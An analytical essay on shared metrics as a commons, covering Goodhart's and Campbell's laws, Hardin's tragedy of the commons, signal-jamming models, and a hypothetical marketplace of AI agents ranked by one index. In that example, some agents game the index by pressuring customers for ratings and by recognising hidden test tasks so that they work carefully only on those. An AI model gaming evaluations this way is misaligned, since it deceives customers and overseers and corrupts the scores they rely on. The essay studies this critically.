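# Shared metrics as a commons: how individual gaming destroys their information, and whether AI agents can protect them together

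## Why an informative metric is a shared good

A metric is a score that stands in for something people value but find hard to observe. Exam marks stand in for learning, credit scores for the chance that a borrower repays, and benchmark results for the usefulness of an AI system. People base choices, payments and regulation on these scores, which help only as long as they predict what they stand in for. Social scientists have warned since the 1970s that scores tend to become less predictive once money, jobs or power depend on them.

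When many parties share one metric, each can raise its own score without improving. Each time one does, the scores become a slightly worse guide. This harms everyone who reads them, and often the other parties too, who need readers to keep trusting the scores. A reliable metric is like a clean river in that many people depend on it and any of them can spoil it a little for private gain.

### One index, many agents

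In a hypothetical online marketplace, businesses can hire AI agents from dozens of companies. These agents are software systems in which a language model plans a task, acts on it and adjusts to the result. A customer can't tell in advance which agent will do a good job of, say, sorting out a year of unpaid invoices, so the operator publishes a single index that combines customer ratings with results on test tasks it hides among the real ones. The operator wants the index to track customers' welfare, meaning how much better off an agent's work leaves them, and sends new work to the agents at the top.

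The marketplace is invented, but it closely resembles a setting described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government. In that setting, organisations place their agents on a platform or marketplace that they share with other organisations under common rules. Each organisation gives up the ability to govern every agent in the system, which it had when it ran its agents internally.

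The measured agents are those whose scores the index reports, and the users of the metric are the customers and the operator. Gaming is effort that raises the score without improving the valued thing. For example, an agent might press customers for five stars before they have checked the work, or recognise the operator's test tasks and work carefully only on those. Gaming ability is how easily an agent can raise its score this way, and it varies between agents. Saying that an agent "gains" by gaming means only that it wins more work, which earns its company money, so the argument does not depend on what goes on inside the agent.

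### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a paper on monetary policy. The British authorities had adopted a new way of managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984) described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*. The paper first appeared in the volumes of a 1975 conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976. In the wording that Goodhart (2006) gives, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is stronger than the original, which describes only a tendency.

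The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a similar law in the same decade, while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) cites it alongside Goodhart's. According to Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. A school experiment in Texarkana damaged both the indicator and the activity. Outside contractors were to be paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores stopped measuring learning, and the contractors spent teaching time on those answers.

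Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four causes, only one of which involves gaming. First, every score contains some noise, so picking the highest scorers also selects for luck. Second, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range of scores may fail at the extremes. Third, a regulator's own intervention can break the causal path between proxy and goal. None of these three requires anyone to cheat, and asking the measured agents to behave better would not fix them. In the fourth, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial and connect with Campbell, another party with different goals causes the collapse. The marketplace is an example of this once its agents start to game the metric.

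### Informativeness, with numbers

Both laws concern a weakening link between the score and the valued thing. The strength of that link is the score's informativeness, or how well it predicts the valued thing. One measure of informativeness is the share of variance explained, which is the fraction of the differences in welfare between agents that a straight-line prediction from their scores accounts for. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Another is rank correlation, which compares the ordering of agents by score with their ordering by welfare. It equals 1 when the two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

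Suppose the marketplace has five agents and, unlike in practice, somebody can see the average welfare each delivers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent | Welfare delivered | Score without gaming | Points added by gaming | Score with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 52 | 34 | 86 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| C | 70 | 62 | 20 | 82 |
| D | 80 | 83 | 0 | 83 |
| E | 90 | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 12.8 | 82.8 |

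Without gaming, the index gets the order right except that it puts B ahead of C. The scores explain 88% of the variance in welfare, and the rank correlation is 0.9. If the operator gives two jobs to the two highest scorers, D and E get them, and customers receive an average welfare of 85.

With gaming, the share of variance explained drops to 18% and the rank correlation to 0.4. The two jobs now go to E and A, and customers receive an average of 70, which is what they could expect if the two agents were chosen at random. The agents are no worse at the work than before, but they gamed the metric to different degrees, and the weakest agent gamed it the most.

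Meanwhile, the average score rose by almost 13 points, so an operator who watched only that number would report progress. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a comparable result in a simulation of federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without pooling their data. Once the simulation included parties that gamed the metric, welfare settled at about 0.33 and the public metric at about 0.36, while participation stayed fairly high at 0.64. By the paper's estimate, welfare was about two thirds lower than it would have been under full cooperation.

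The gap between metric and welfare in that simulation is only 0.03, so someone who could see both numbers would still conclude that the metric tracked welfare well. The loss is visible only in comparison with the cooperative benchmark, which nobody observes outside a simulation. The result also concerns the levels of welfare and the metric, whereas informativeness in the table is about telling one agent from another. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a system can do badly while its indicators look fine, but weaker evidence that gaming makes a metric rank agents wrongly.

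### Public goods, common-pool resources and Hardin's pasture

Economists sort goods by two properties, both of which come in degrees. A good is excludable if its provider can easily keep people from using it. It is rival, or subtractable, if one person's use leaves less for others. A sandwich is both. A cinema showing with plenty of empty seats is excludable but not rival, which makes it a toll good or club good. A weather forecast on the radio is neither, since any number of people can hear it and nobody can easily stop them. That makes it a public good. A fishery is hard to fence off, but every catch leaves fewer fish, so it is a common-pool resource.

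People tend to supply too little of a public good, because those who don't pay can still enjoy it, but they tend to overuse a common-pool resource. Either problem can be a social dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting (not paying, or overfishing) whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated.

The best-known account of overuse is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). It describes a pasture open to all, where a herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, so his gain is nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other herds needed, but all the herdsmen share that cost, so his part of it is "only a fraction of -1". He therefore gains by adding the animal. The same is true of the next animal, and for every other herdsman, so they keep adding animals until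 the pasture fails.

Hardin then applies nearly the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons, such as sewage or fumes, instead of taking something out. A factory owner finds that his share of the harm from his waste costs him less than cleaning the waste would, so he discharges it, and so does everyone else.

Later scholars objected that Hardin's pasture had no rules, yet he treated its fate as that of anything people hold in common. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, calls this confusion of open access with shared ownership the error that later commons research set out to correct, chiefly through the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that ran pastures and fisheries under their own rules, some of them for centuries. According to Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance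 with Positive Commons Principles*, Hardin partly conceded the point in 1998 by narrowing his claim to the "unmanaged commons". His calculation still describes what each party faces before anyone has made rules.

### Where informativeness fits

When a customer consults the index and hires agent E, the index remains just as informative for the next customer. The operator has published it, so nobody can easily keep a customer from reading it. Its informativeness is therefore a public good for the customers who use it. The operator could put the index behind a subscription, which would make it a toll good, but one customer's reading would still not make it less informative for others.

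The measured agents, by contrast, draw on customers' willingness to believe a high score, and each act of gaming gives customers a little less reason to believe one. When A adds 34 points to its own score by gaming, D's honest 83 loses most of its meaning, although D did nothing. Exclusion is hard here too. The operator can easily remove an agent from the index, but finding out which agent deserves it costs money, since a gamed 86 looks just like an earned one. For the agents, informativeness therefore behaves like a common-pool resource, because it is subtractable and excluding those who deplete it is hard.

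Garrido-Merchán reaches a related classification by a different argument. He divides the resources behind AI into five layers, one of which is knowledge and evaluation, including benchmarks. Following earlier work on knowledge as a commons, he argues that copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, but that curating, documenting and hosting it take labour and infrastructure that people can exhaust. A neglected index would suffer from that scarcity, but the table shows a different one. Even if the marketplace operator had unlimited staff for upkeep, A's 34 points would do the same damage.

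Hardin's polluted river is a better analogy for the index than his pasture. In the pasture, a herdsman's cow gets the grass that the other cows lose, but when agent A gains points, nobody gets the information that customers lose. A added something to the index that works like a pollutant. The motives are also similar. Hardin's factory owner discharges waste because cleaning it costs more, and a company may game because improving its agent costs more.

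Zhou and Ianchenko apply the same model to another immaterial resource, the source code of the Linux operating system's kernel. Contributors earn standing among programmers by getting their changes accepted, and some of those changes carry bugs. Zhou and Ianchenko argue that these bugs, whether accidental or deliberate, accumulate as a shared burden, which they call a negative common-pool resource. They prefer this description to one that treats high code quality as a stock to be protected from depletion, because contributors add to the code and extract nothing from it.

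Whether an index is more like a pasture or like air and water affects how it can be protected. Hardin thought that private property, or something like it, could save a pasture, because the owner of a fenced plot bears the loss from overgrazing it. Air and water "cannot readily be fenced", so he prescribed laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. An index is even harder to divide into private plots because its value lies in comparison. One agent's score, with no others to compare it to, would give a customer very little information.

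### What the comparison requires

The claim that the index is a commons is empirical and depends on three conditions: gaming must reduce the information in the index, the measured agents must be worse off when that information is lost, and no single agent may bear most of the loss. Any of these conditions can fail, and the problem that remains depends on which one does.

Gaming doesn't always make a metric less informative. If all five agents in the table add 20 points to their ungamed scores, the index no longer shows how good an agent is in absolute terms. But their order stays the same, the scores still explain 88% of the variance, and the same two agents get the work. The gaming is wasteful but harmless for the purpose of choosing an agent. Gaming can even make the scores more informative. If A adds nothing, B 5, C 10, D 15 and E 20, so that better agents also game more, the share of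 variance explained rises to 95%. Gaming harms the ranking when differences in how much agents game don't correspond to differences in welfare.

Whether the agents lose depends on how customers react. If customers who have been burned leave the marketplace, or pay less for every agent because they can't tell which are good, then gaming by individual agents hurts all the measured agents. If customers are captive, the agents avoid this loss. In Texarkana, pupils lost an education and whoever relied on the scores lost a measurement, while the contractors' pay rose with the scores whether or not the scores were still informative. The harm fell on others, as when a factory pollutes a river upstream of somebody else's town. This may well be worse than a tragedy of the commons, because the polluters have no reason of their own to agree to stop.

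Some agents may benefit from a ruined index even when the agents as a group lose. If the index is accurate and there are two jobs to hand out, D and E get one each, and A, B and C get nothing. If the index became pure noise, each of the five would get 0.4 of a job on average, so D and E would be much worse off but the other three, a majority, would be better off. A, B and C have a reason to protect the index only if they expect to improve enough to win work through it. The common interest in a metric is therefore stronger where lower-ranked agents also get work and where rankings change, and weaker where the same two agents always win.

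The condition about shares comes from Hardin's calculation. Suppose one act of gaming brings an agent 10 units of profit and, by eroding customers' trust, costs the measured agents 40 units between them. Among ten agents of equal size, the one that games bears 4 of the 40 and comes out 6 ahead. An agent with half the market bears 20 and comes out 10 behind, so it has reason to leave the index alone. With these figures, an agent with a quarter of the market breaks even. "Most of the loss" is therefore imprecise, since the condition is that each agent's share of the loss stays smaller than its gain.

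Experiments with learning agents fit this reasoning. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) includes a game called Commons Harvest, in which agents pick apples, and the more they pick, the more slowly the apples regrow. The picker keeps the apple, but the slower regrowth affects everyone. With two to four players, all five training runs kept good results. With five to seven, performance collapsed because the agents ate every apple and nothing could grow back. According to the paper, each player's share of the harm had become small enough that overpicking benefited the picker. The threshold between four and five players is surely specific to this game. In another game from the same paper, where harvesting mushrooms makes more of them spawn, extra players raised total welfare.

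The sum depends on the number of separate interests, which can be much smaller than the number of agents. If one company ran all the agents in the marketplace and cared about their joint income, it would bear the whole loss, and even a thousand agents would pose no commons problem, though the customers might still have one. Real marketplaces will probably have several companies, each running many agents. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, analyse a similar structure, in which each population has a high-level decision-maker who influences its members, and all the populations draw on one resource. At equilibrium, where no decision-maker can gain by changing course alone, the resource is in worse condition the more populations there are. But under some settings of the model it never runs out, however many populations join. A marketplace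 with many companies could likewise end up with an index that is poor but still carries some information.

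## How gaming removes information from a score

A score can keep all its information even when every agent games it. If every agent in the marketplace adds the same 20 points, the ranking stays the same, and customers who know about the inflation can subtract it to recover the honest scores.

### When everyone games equally

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes a model stock market in which managers pass up good investments to raise current earnings, hoping to mislead investors about what their firms are worth. Investors expect inflated earnings and allow for them, so the managers fool nobody. The managers continue because each takes the investors' expectations as given. If investors subtract 20 from every firm's reported earnings, a firm that has not inflated them appears to have earned 20 less than it did.

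Economists call this signal jamming, meaning effort to distort a signal whose readers already expect the distortion and correct for it. Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) studied similar incentives in workers' careers. Employers judge a worker's ability from past performance and set each period's wage by the output they expect. The worker therefore has a reason to take hidden actions that improve today's performance, since it affects later wages. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of Holmström's mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

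In Stein's model, firms forgo good investments to inflate their earnings. This harms the firms, but investors can still get information from the earnings. They can do so only because they can work out how much every firm inflates and subtract that amount.

### When some agents game more easily than others

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models people who can distort the data behind their scores, where only the person herself knows how easily she can do it. If it is equally easy for everyone, they all distort by the same amount and the reader can subtract it. If it is easier for some than for others, the reader can't distinguish a strong candidate who distorts little from a weaker one who distorts a lot. Ball gives the example of credit scores, which a consumer can improve by spreading her spending over several cards. This lowers the share of her credit limit that she uses on each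 card but doesn't make her any less likely to default. A lender who sees a good score therefore can't tell whether the borrower is reliable or has merely learned how the formula works.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem under more general assumptions. Each agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can go beyond that. Observers see only the resulting action, which reflects both. The main result is that higher stakes make the action reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Agents who can game easily respond most to a bigger prize, so differences in gaming account for more of the variation in scores.

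*Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a later paper by Frankel and Kartik (2021), applies the idea to web search. The natural action is a site's relevance to a query, and gaming ability is the owner's skill at search engine optimisation, or willingness to engage in it. A search engine that sees only the site's text and metadata can't fully separate relevance from gaming ability.

### A worked illustration

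A simplified version of the 2021 paper's linear model shows how much information gaming removes. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real metric.

An agent's score is its quality plus its gaming, g. Gaming reduces the agent's payoff by g²/(2γ), where γ is its gaming ability, so the same amount of gaming reduces the payoff less when γ is higher. Only the agent knows its gaming ability, which is independent of its quality. Quality has a variance of 1, which only sets the units, and gaming ability has a variance of v.

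Users predict quality from the score with a straight line. For each extra point of score they raise their estimate by w, the weight they put on the score. The agent benefits in proportion to that estimate, so one more point is worth w to it. At a level of gaming g, one more point costs g/γ. The agent keeps adding points until cost and benefit are equal, which gives

g = wγ.

The score is therefore quality plus wγ. Since the two parts are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the score is 1 + w²v. The best weight for a straight-line prediction is the covariance of score and quality (a measure of how far they move together) divided by the variance of the score. The gaming part is unrelated to quality, so that covariance is simply the variance of quality, 1. Hence w = 1/(1 + w²v), or

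w(1 + w²v) = 1.

A weight that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because it is the best weight for the scores that agents produce in response to it. The share of variance explained, which is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, also equals 1/(1 + w²v) here. So w measures both how much users should trust the score and how informative it is.

If v is 0, w is 1 and the score reveals quality completely. If v is 1, w is about 0.68, since 0.682 × (1 + 0.465) rounds to 1.00. Frankel and Kartik report the same value for this case. If v is 10, w is about 0.39, since 0.393 × (1 + 1.54) also rounds to 1.00.

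| Variance of gaming ability (v) | Share of quality variance explained (equals w) | Share explained if users kept a weight of 1 | Average cost of gaming, as a multiple of average gaming ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The average level of gaming ability does not appear in the equation for w. Users can allow for average inflation through the constant term in their prediction, as Stein's investors do, so they lose information only when agents differ in gaming ability.

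Wasted effort, shown in the last column, behaves quite differently. Gaming costs an agent w²γ/2, so for a given average gaming ability, agents waste the most effort when v is 0 and the score is perfectly informative. They waste very little when v is 100, because customers who barely trust the score give agents little reason to inflate it. Someone who judged the state of an index by how hard the agents were gaming it could therefore get things backwards. (What the effort does to the agents' own payoffs is a separate matter, taken up in the next section.)

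Users' distrust also explains why scores lose information so slowly. If users took scores at face value, then at a variance of 10 the scores would explain only 9% of the variance in quality, compared with 39% when users discount them. Users might do even better by committing in advance to a weight below the fixed point.

Users may not find the fixed point easily. Frankel and Kartik describe a decision-maker who gathers new data after each round of gaming and re-estimates the weight, perhaps until it stops changing. In the illustration, this works when v is 1. Starting from full trust, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and closes in on 0.68. When v is 10 and users respond fully to the latest data each time, the weight never settles and ends up swinging between about 0.89 and 0.11. Users then trust the index most in the rounds when it is least informative. In this model the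 swings persist whenever v is above 4, though users who adjusted more gradually could damp them.

Strictly speaking, gaming here replaces information instead of erasing it. The score explains a share w of the variance in quality and the remaining share, 1 − w, of the variance in gaming ability. At v = 10 it measures how well agents game better than how well they work. Information about gaming ability is useless to a customer with a year of unpaid invoices, though it might help someone recruiting specialists in search engine optimisation.

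### More readers, higher stakes

*Muddled Information* also identifies an externality, a cost that some people's choices impose on others. Frankel and Kartik find that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave existing observers less informed. With more observers, an agent gains more from a high score and so games it more, which can make the score less informative for everyone who uses it.

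In the illustration with v = 1, the index explains 68% of the variance in quality. If a second marketplace of the same size starts hiring from the same index, each extra point is worth w to an agent in each marketplace, so the agent games by 2wγ and the equation becomes w(1 + 4w²) = 1. The solution is w = 0.5, which means the index now explains 50% of the variance. The first marketplace's customers lose 18 percentage points of explained variance without changing anything they do, and the average cost of gaming more than doubles. The second marketplace's customers had no information before and now have an index that explains 50% of the variance, so opening the index may still be worthwhile overall.

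An index is only partly a public good for its users. Reading the scores doesn't make them less useful to anyone else, but a customer who hires based on them increases the reward for gaming, which makes the scores less informative for other customers. A single customer's effect is tiny, but a large platform or a government that adopts an existing benchmark as its hiring criterion could do much more harm, and it would have no particular reason to consider the loss to the benchmark's earlier users.

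### Choosing from the top

The share of variance explained is an average over all agents, but the operator sends work only to the highest scorers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how well a measure tracks a goal among the options that score highest on it. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and in their main results they assume that the two are independent, as quality and gaming are in the illustration.

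Whether a high score still indicates quality depends on how often very large discrepancies between the two occur. A very high score can come from a very good agent or from an ordinary one that gamed the metric heavily. If gaming follows a normal distribution, huge amounts of it are very rare, and the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly. If gaming instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, enormous values turn up now and then, and the correlation at the top can become negative, so that past some point a higher score indicates a worse agent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, as opposed to a weak one, where chasing higher scores is merely useless.

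They derive a cautious rule for cases with thick tails. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are rough, and nobody knows the tail of gaming ability among AI agents. But it's easy to imagine a thick one, where most agents gain a few points by pestering customers for good reviews while one discovers how to recognise every hidden test task.

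### When gaming ability goes with quality

This section has so far assumed that gaming ability is independent of quality. Frankel and Kartik give one example where the two may rise together and one where gaming may go with lower quality. Students who are well prepared for university may also be better at studying to the test, since family resources help with both. Online sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

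If quality and gaming ability have correlation r and both variances stay at 1, the best weight solves w = (1 + rw)/(1 + 2rw + w²), and the share of variance in quality that the score explains is w(1 + rw) rather than w. That share is about 85% when r = 0.5, 68% when r = 0, and about 47% when r = −0.5. In the marketplace table, the correlation between the welfare that the five agents delivered and the points they added by gaming was about −0.8, which is largely why the index deteriorated so badly there.

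In the best case, gaming removes no information from a score. If better agents can always raise their scores more easily than worse ones, they raise them further, and each level of quality ends up with its own score. Users can then infer each agent's quality exactly, even though everyone may be exaggerating. Economists have known this case since Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling, which Frankel and Kartik use as a point of contrast.

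Even the short-sighted cost-cutting in Stein's model can be informative for similar reasons. In the model in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026), managers know privately whether a fall in their firm's value is temporary. Those whose trouble is temporary cut investment to boost earnings, which signals financial strength to investors. Firms with strong fundamentals don't need to do this, so the firms that cut investment in this model are neither the weakest nor the strongest.

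The worst case is a market where only the bad agents game. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who watches a startup's performance reports and can withdraw when an opportunity arises. A viable startup's reports tend to improve on their own. An unviable startup's reports stay flat, with random fluctuations, unless its founders secretly pay to imitate a viable one.

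More precise reports help the investor if she rarely has the opportunity to withdraw. If she has frequent opportunities, more precision helps up to a point and then hurts. A very precise report would quickly expose an unviable startup that didn't imitate, so its founders imitate almost all the time, and in the limit the investor does no better than with no report at all. She also learns nothing useful when both sides become extremely patient. Imitation is most intense when she is about to withdraw, so expected performance often spikes before the relationship ends. Similarly, a more accurate index may not give the marketplace operator more information if the accuracy also makes agents more eager to game it.

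### When effort also improves quality

A company that wants a higher score may build a better agent. That isn't gaming under the definition used here, but in practice the same effort often produces both gaming and real improvement. If half of every point gained through effort reflects real improvement, and the illustration is otherwise unchanged (v = 1 and no correlation), the score explains about 92% of the variance in the resulting quality instead of 68%, and average quality rises too. If every point gained reflected only real improvement, the score would lose no information.

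Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested whether higher stakes make scores on a real exam less informative. Brazil's ENEM began in 1998 to inform the public about high school performance. The education ministry redesigned it in 2009 so that universities could use it for admissions, and the selective federal universities adopted it at different times in the following years. Many students therefore took the same exam with little at stake, while similar students in other states or years were competing for places at the best universities in their state. Reyes and colleagues measured how results changed as universities adopted the exam, using students who would probably have taken it anyway.

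Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by roughly 10%. The gains were especially large at private schools that focused their curriculum on test preparation. Critics of such exams would predict this. But the correlation between scores and later university outcomes, such as staying enrolled and graduating, also rose by roughly 10 to 30%. It rose even among students on the same degree programmes, so admission to better programmes can't be the whole explanation. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the wage data came too early in the students' careers.

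The finding is compatible with *Muddled Information*. Frankel and Kartik's result concerns what a score reveals about the natural action, which here is the mark a student would get with nothing at stake. Universities, however, care about who will do well on their courses, and that may depend partly on the capacity to prepare hard for an exam. Reyes and colleagues also found that private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve more in those that best predicted success at university. Preparation may have taught the students something useful or revealed who was diligent, and the data can't fully separate these explanations. Either would make the exam more informative, but the gap between rich and poor would also widen.

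The breadth of the exam probably helped. The redesigned ENEM has 180 questions in four subjects and an essay, so a student who wants a much better mark has to learn a fair amount of mathematics and science. An agent in the marketplace that can recognise a few hidden test tasks can gain points much more easily, and doing so doesn't help it with the next customer's invoices.

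## Why agents game a metric they all need

A less informative score hurts its users, but it may not hurt the agents it measures, since a company can profit from its customers' mistakes. Gaming is a tragedy of the commons for the agents only if they are worse off when everyone games and each still does better by gaming than by holding back. Both conditions are easy to check in the linear model from the previous section.

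### What stopping would cost one agent

The variance of gaming ability stays at 1, so users put a weight w of about 0.68 on the score. The average gaming ability is also 1. An agent gains 1 when users' estimate of its quality rises by 1, or one standard deviation of quality.

An agent of average quality and average gaming ability adds 0.68 points to its score by gaming. Users raise their estimate of the agent by w, or 0.68, for each point, so it gains w², or 0.47. The effort offsets half of that gain, w²/2, or 0.23. If this agent stopped gaming while the others carried on, it would be 0.23 worse off.

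Yet the agent doesn't benefit when everyone games the metric. Users allow for average inflation, as investors do in Stein's stock market, so the agent just loses the 0.23 it spent on effort. It would lose another 0.23 if it were the only one to stop.

The table compares its payoff in four situations with what it would get if nobody gamed.

| | The others don't game | The others game |
|---|---|---|
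| This agent doesn't game | 0 | −0.47 |
| This agent games | +0.50 | −0.23 |

For the average agent, this is a social dilemma.

The temptation to game is more than twice as large in an honest market. If the others don't game, users can take scores at face value (w = 1), so a lone gamer adds a whole point, earning 1 and spending 0.5. A marketplace that made its index trustworthy would raise the reward for the first agent to game it.

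More optimistic expectations wouldn't stop the agents from gaming the metric. In a closely related model, Ball proved that there is exactly one equilibrium in linear strategies, and that everyone in it distorts in proportion to their ability to do so. The agents therefore have no other, more honest linear equilibrium to settle on, although repeated dealings can change this, as a later section explains.

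### Who gains when everyone games

The average agent loses, but some agents gain. An agent with gaming ability γ earns w²γ by gaming and spends w²γ/2 on it, while users' allowance for average inflation costs it w² times the average gaming ability. For an agent of average quality, the net effect of universal gaming is therefore

w²(γ/2 − average γ).

This is positive for any agent with more than twice the average gaming ability.

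The effect of gaming on an agent also depends on its quality, because users who give the score a weight of 0.68 instead of 1 pull all their estimates towards the average. An agent whose quality is one standard deviation below average now looks only 0.68 standard deviations below it, a gain of 0.32. An agent one standard deviation above average loses the same amount. The next table adds the two effects and shows how each kind of agent fares when everyone games, compared with nobody gaming.

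| Gaming ability | Quality 1 below average | Average quality | Quality 1 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cannot game) | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.78 |
| 1 (average) | +0.08 | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| 2 | +0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 4 | +0.78 | +0.47 | +0.15 |

Good agents that can't game the metric lose the most. Some weak agents gain with only average gaming ability, and a very skilled gamer gains even if its work is above average.

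The number of agents that gain from universal gaming depends on how gaming ability is distributed. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution, which fits an average and a variance of 1, and quality follows a normal one. Then about 14% of agents have more than twice the average gaming ability, and about a quarter of all agents gain once quality is taken into account. The other three quarters would benefit from a ban that worked perfectly and used no resources. They would probably win a vote on it, but the agents that gain from gaming may fight harder. An agent of average quality with four times the average gaming ability gains 0.47, twice what the average agent loses, so it would have reason to put up to twice as much effort into opposing the ban as the average agent would put into supporting it.

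### Why lost information need not hurt the agents

In this model, users' estimates may be wrong about particular agents but are right on average, so total reputation is fixed and whatever one agent gains, the others lose. The average agent's loss of 0.23 comes entirely from wasted effort. The loss of information doesn't reduce the agents' combined rewards, but it moves rewards from good agents to bad ones.

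Losing this information harms the users. They would know each agent's quality exactly if no agent gamed the metric, but with gaming their typical error (the root mean square) is 0.56 of a standard deviation. They hire based on these inaccurate estimates.

The interests of agents and users can therefore differ sharply. Gaming wastes the most effort when all agents can game equally easily, so the agents as a group have the strongest reason to stop then, even though gaming does users no harm. Gaming wastes less effort as the agents' abilities to game diverge, so they have almost no reason to stop when it has ruined the index.

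### When users spend less

Once disappointed customers leave or spend less, the total is no longer fixed, so the agents share the users' loss. Each agent then faces the same calculation as the herdsman in Hardin's pasture.

Suppose gaming the metric once earns an agent $1 but drives away $10 of business, a loss that n agents, including the one gaming, share equally. The agent games if its share of the loss, $10/n, is less than $1. It therefore abstains in a group of five, where its share is $2, and games in a group of 20, where its share is $0.50.

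If all 20 agents game once, each gains 1 but bears 10, a twentieth of the total damage, and so ends up 9 worse off. If there were only five agents and all of them gamed once, each would also end up 9 worse off. In this example, a larger group is less able to avoid universal gaming, but its members don't each lose more from it.

Differences in gaming ability weaken restraint in small groups too. If one of the five agents could gain 3 by gaming the metric once, it would, because its share of the loss is only 2. The other four would also lose 2 each, even though they hadn't gamed the metric.

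### Firms that share a name

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, derive a similar effect of group size for producers who sell under one name. They treat the name's reputation as a common resource, which a firm depletes when it sells a poor product at a price based on the group's past quality. Their main case is Washington apples. The grading system rewarded growers for colour, shape and size but not for taste, which buyers can't check in the shop. People disappointed by one apple tend to eat fewer, or to switch to other varieties or fruits, which hurts every grower in the state.

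In the model, N identical firms each sell one unit, and buyers can't trace a unit to the firm that made it. The price depends on the group's reputation, which moves towards the current average quality at a speed k. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. In the long run, each firm's quality settles where

p′ = (1 + rN/k)c′.

Here p′ is how much the price rises with a small improvement in reputation, and c′ is how much a small improvement in quality costs. The number of firms, N, matters because each firm pays the whole cost of improving its own quality but raises the average by only 1/N of the improvement.

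If r/k is 0.1, for example, the term in brackets is 1.1 for one firm, 1.5 for five and 3 for 20. Twenty firms therefore stop improving quality when a better reputation is still worth three times what the better quality costs. If the price rises one for one with reputation and the cost of quality is half its square, quality drops from 0.91 with one firm to 0.67 with five and 0.33 with 20.

These numbers may understate the problem. The formula assumes that when the shared reputation falls, the other firms lower their own quality by the same amount, which gives each firm an extra reason to protect it. Winfree and McCluskey infer this because quality equals reputation in the long run, but that doesn't show how firms respond to a change. If the others kept their quality fixed, as the paper assumes when it analyses a single cheating firm, the term in brackets would be N(1 + r/k), or 22 for 20 firms.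 Quality falls with group size under either assumption, but how steeply is uncertain.

The evidence from the apple trade is suggestive at best. An earlier study by McCluskey and two colleagues used market data from 1996 to 1999 and found that Washington apples had a good but declining reputation. That fits the model, although a decline in one industry can't show that the number of growers caused it. A dispute over old fruit illustrates the conflict of interest more directly. The industry persuaded the state legislature to pass a law that generally prohibited selling the previous year's crop as fresh after 1 October. One packing house sued, and in 2002 a county judge struck down the law.

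Winfree and McCluskey stress that their result depends on buyers being unable to trace quality to a firm. But the marketplace index lists every agent by name. A customer whose invoices were handled badly can blame the agent responsible and hire another from the list, in which case that agent bears most of the loss. The group-size problem arises to the extent that she instead blames the index and stops trusting everyone's scores.

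### Who does well in a ruined commons

A few agents may prefer overuse to restraint even when overuse shrinks the total. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, models investors who share a resource that yields less per unit of investment as total investment rises. Each investor expands until investing more would no longer raise its profit. As the number of investors N grows, the typical investor's investment and its profit per unit invested each shrink roughly as 1/N, so its profit shrinks roughly as 1/N². Under cooperation, profit would shrink only as 1/N. With ten times as many investors, the typical investor would therefore earn about a hundredth of the original profit, compared with a tenth under cooperation.

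An investor with much lower costs can escape this. In one of Gros's examples, 18 investors with similar costs share the resource until a lower-cost one joins and forces three of them out. His formulas imply that the newcomer earns about seven times as much as its nearest rival. If all 16 remaining investors agreed to invest equal amounts and chose the total that maximised their joint profit, the newcomer would earn about half as much, and its nearest rival more than three times as much, as they do without the agreement.

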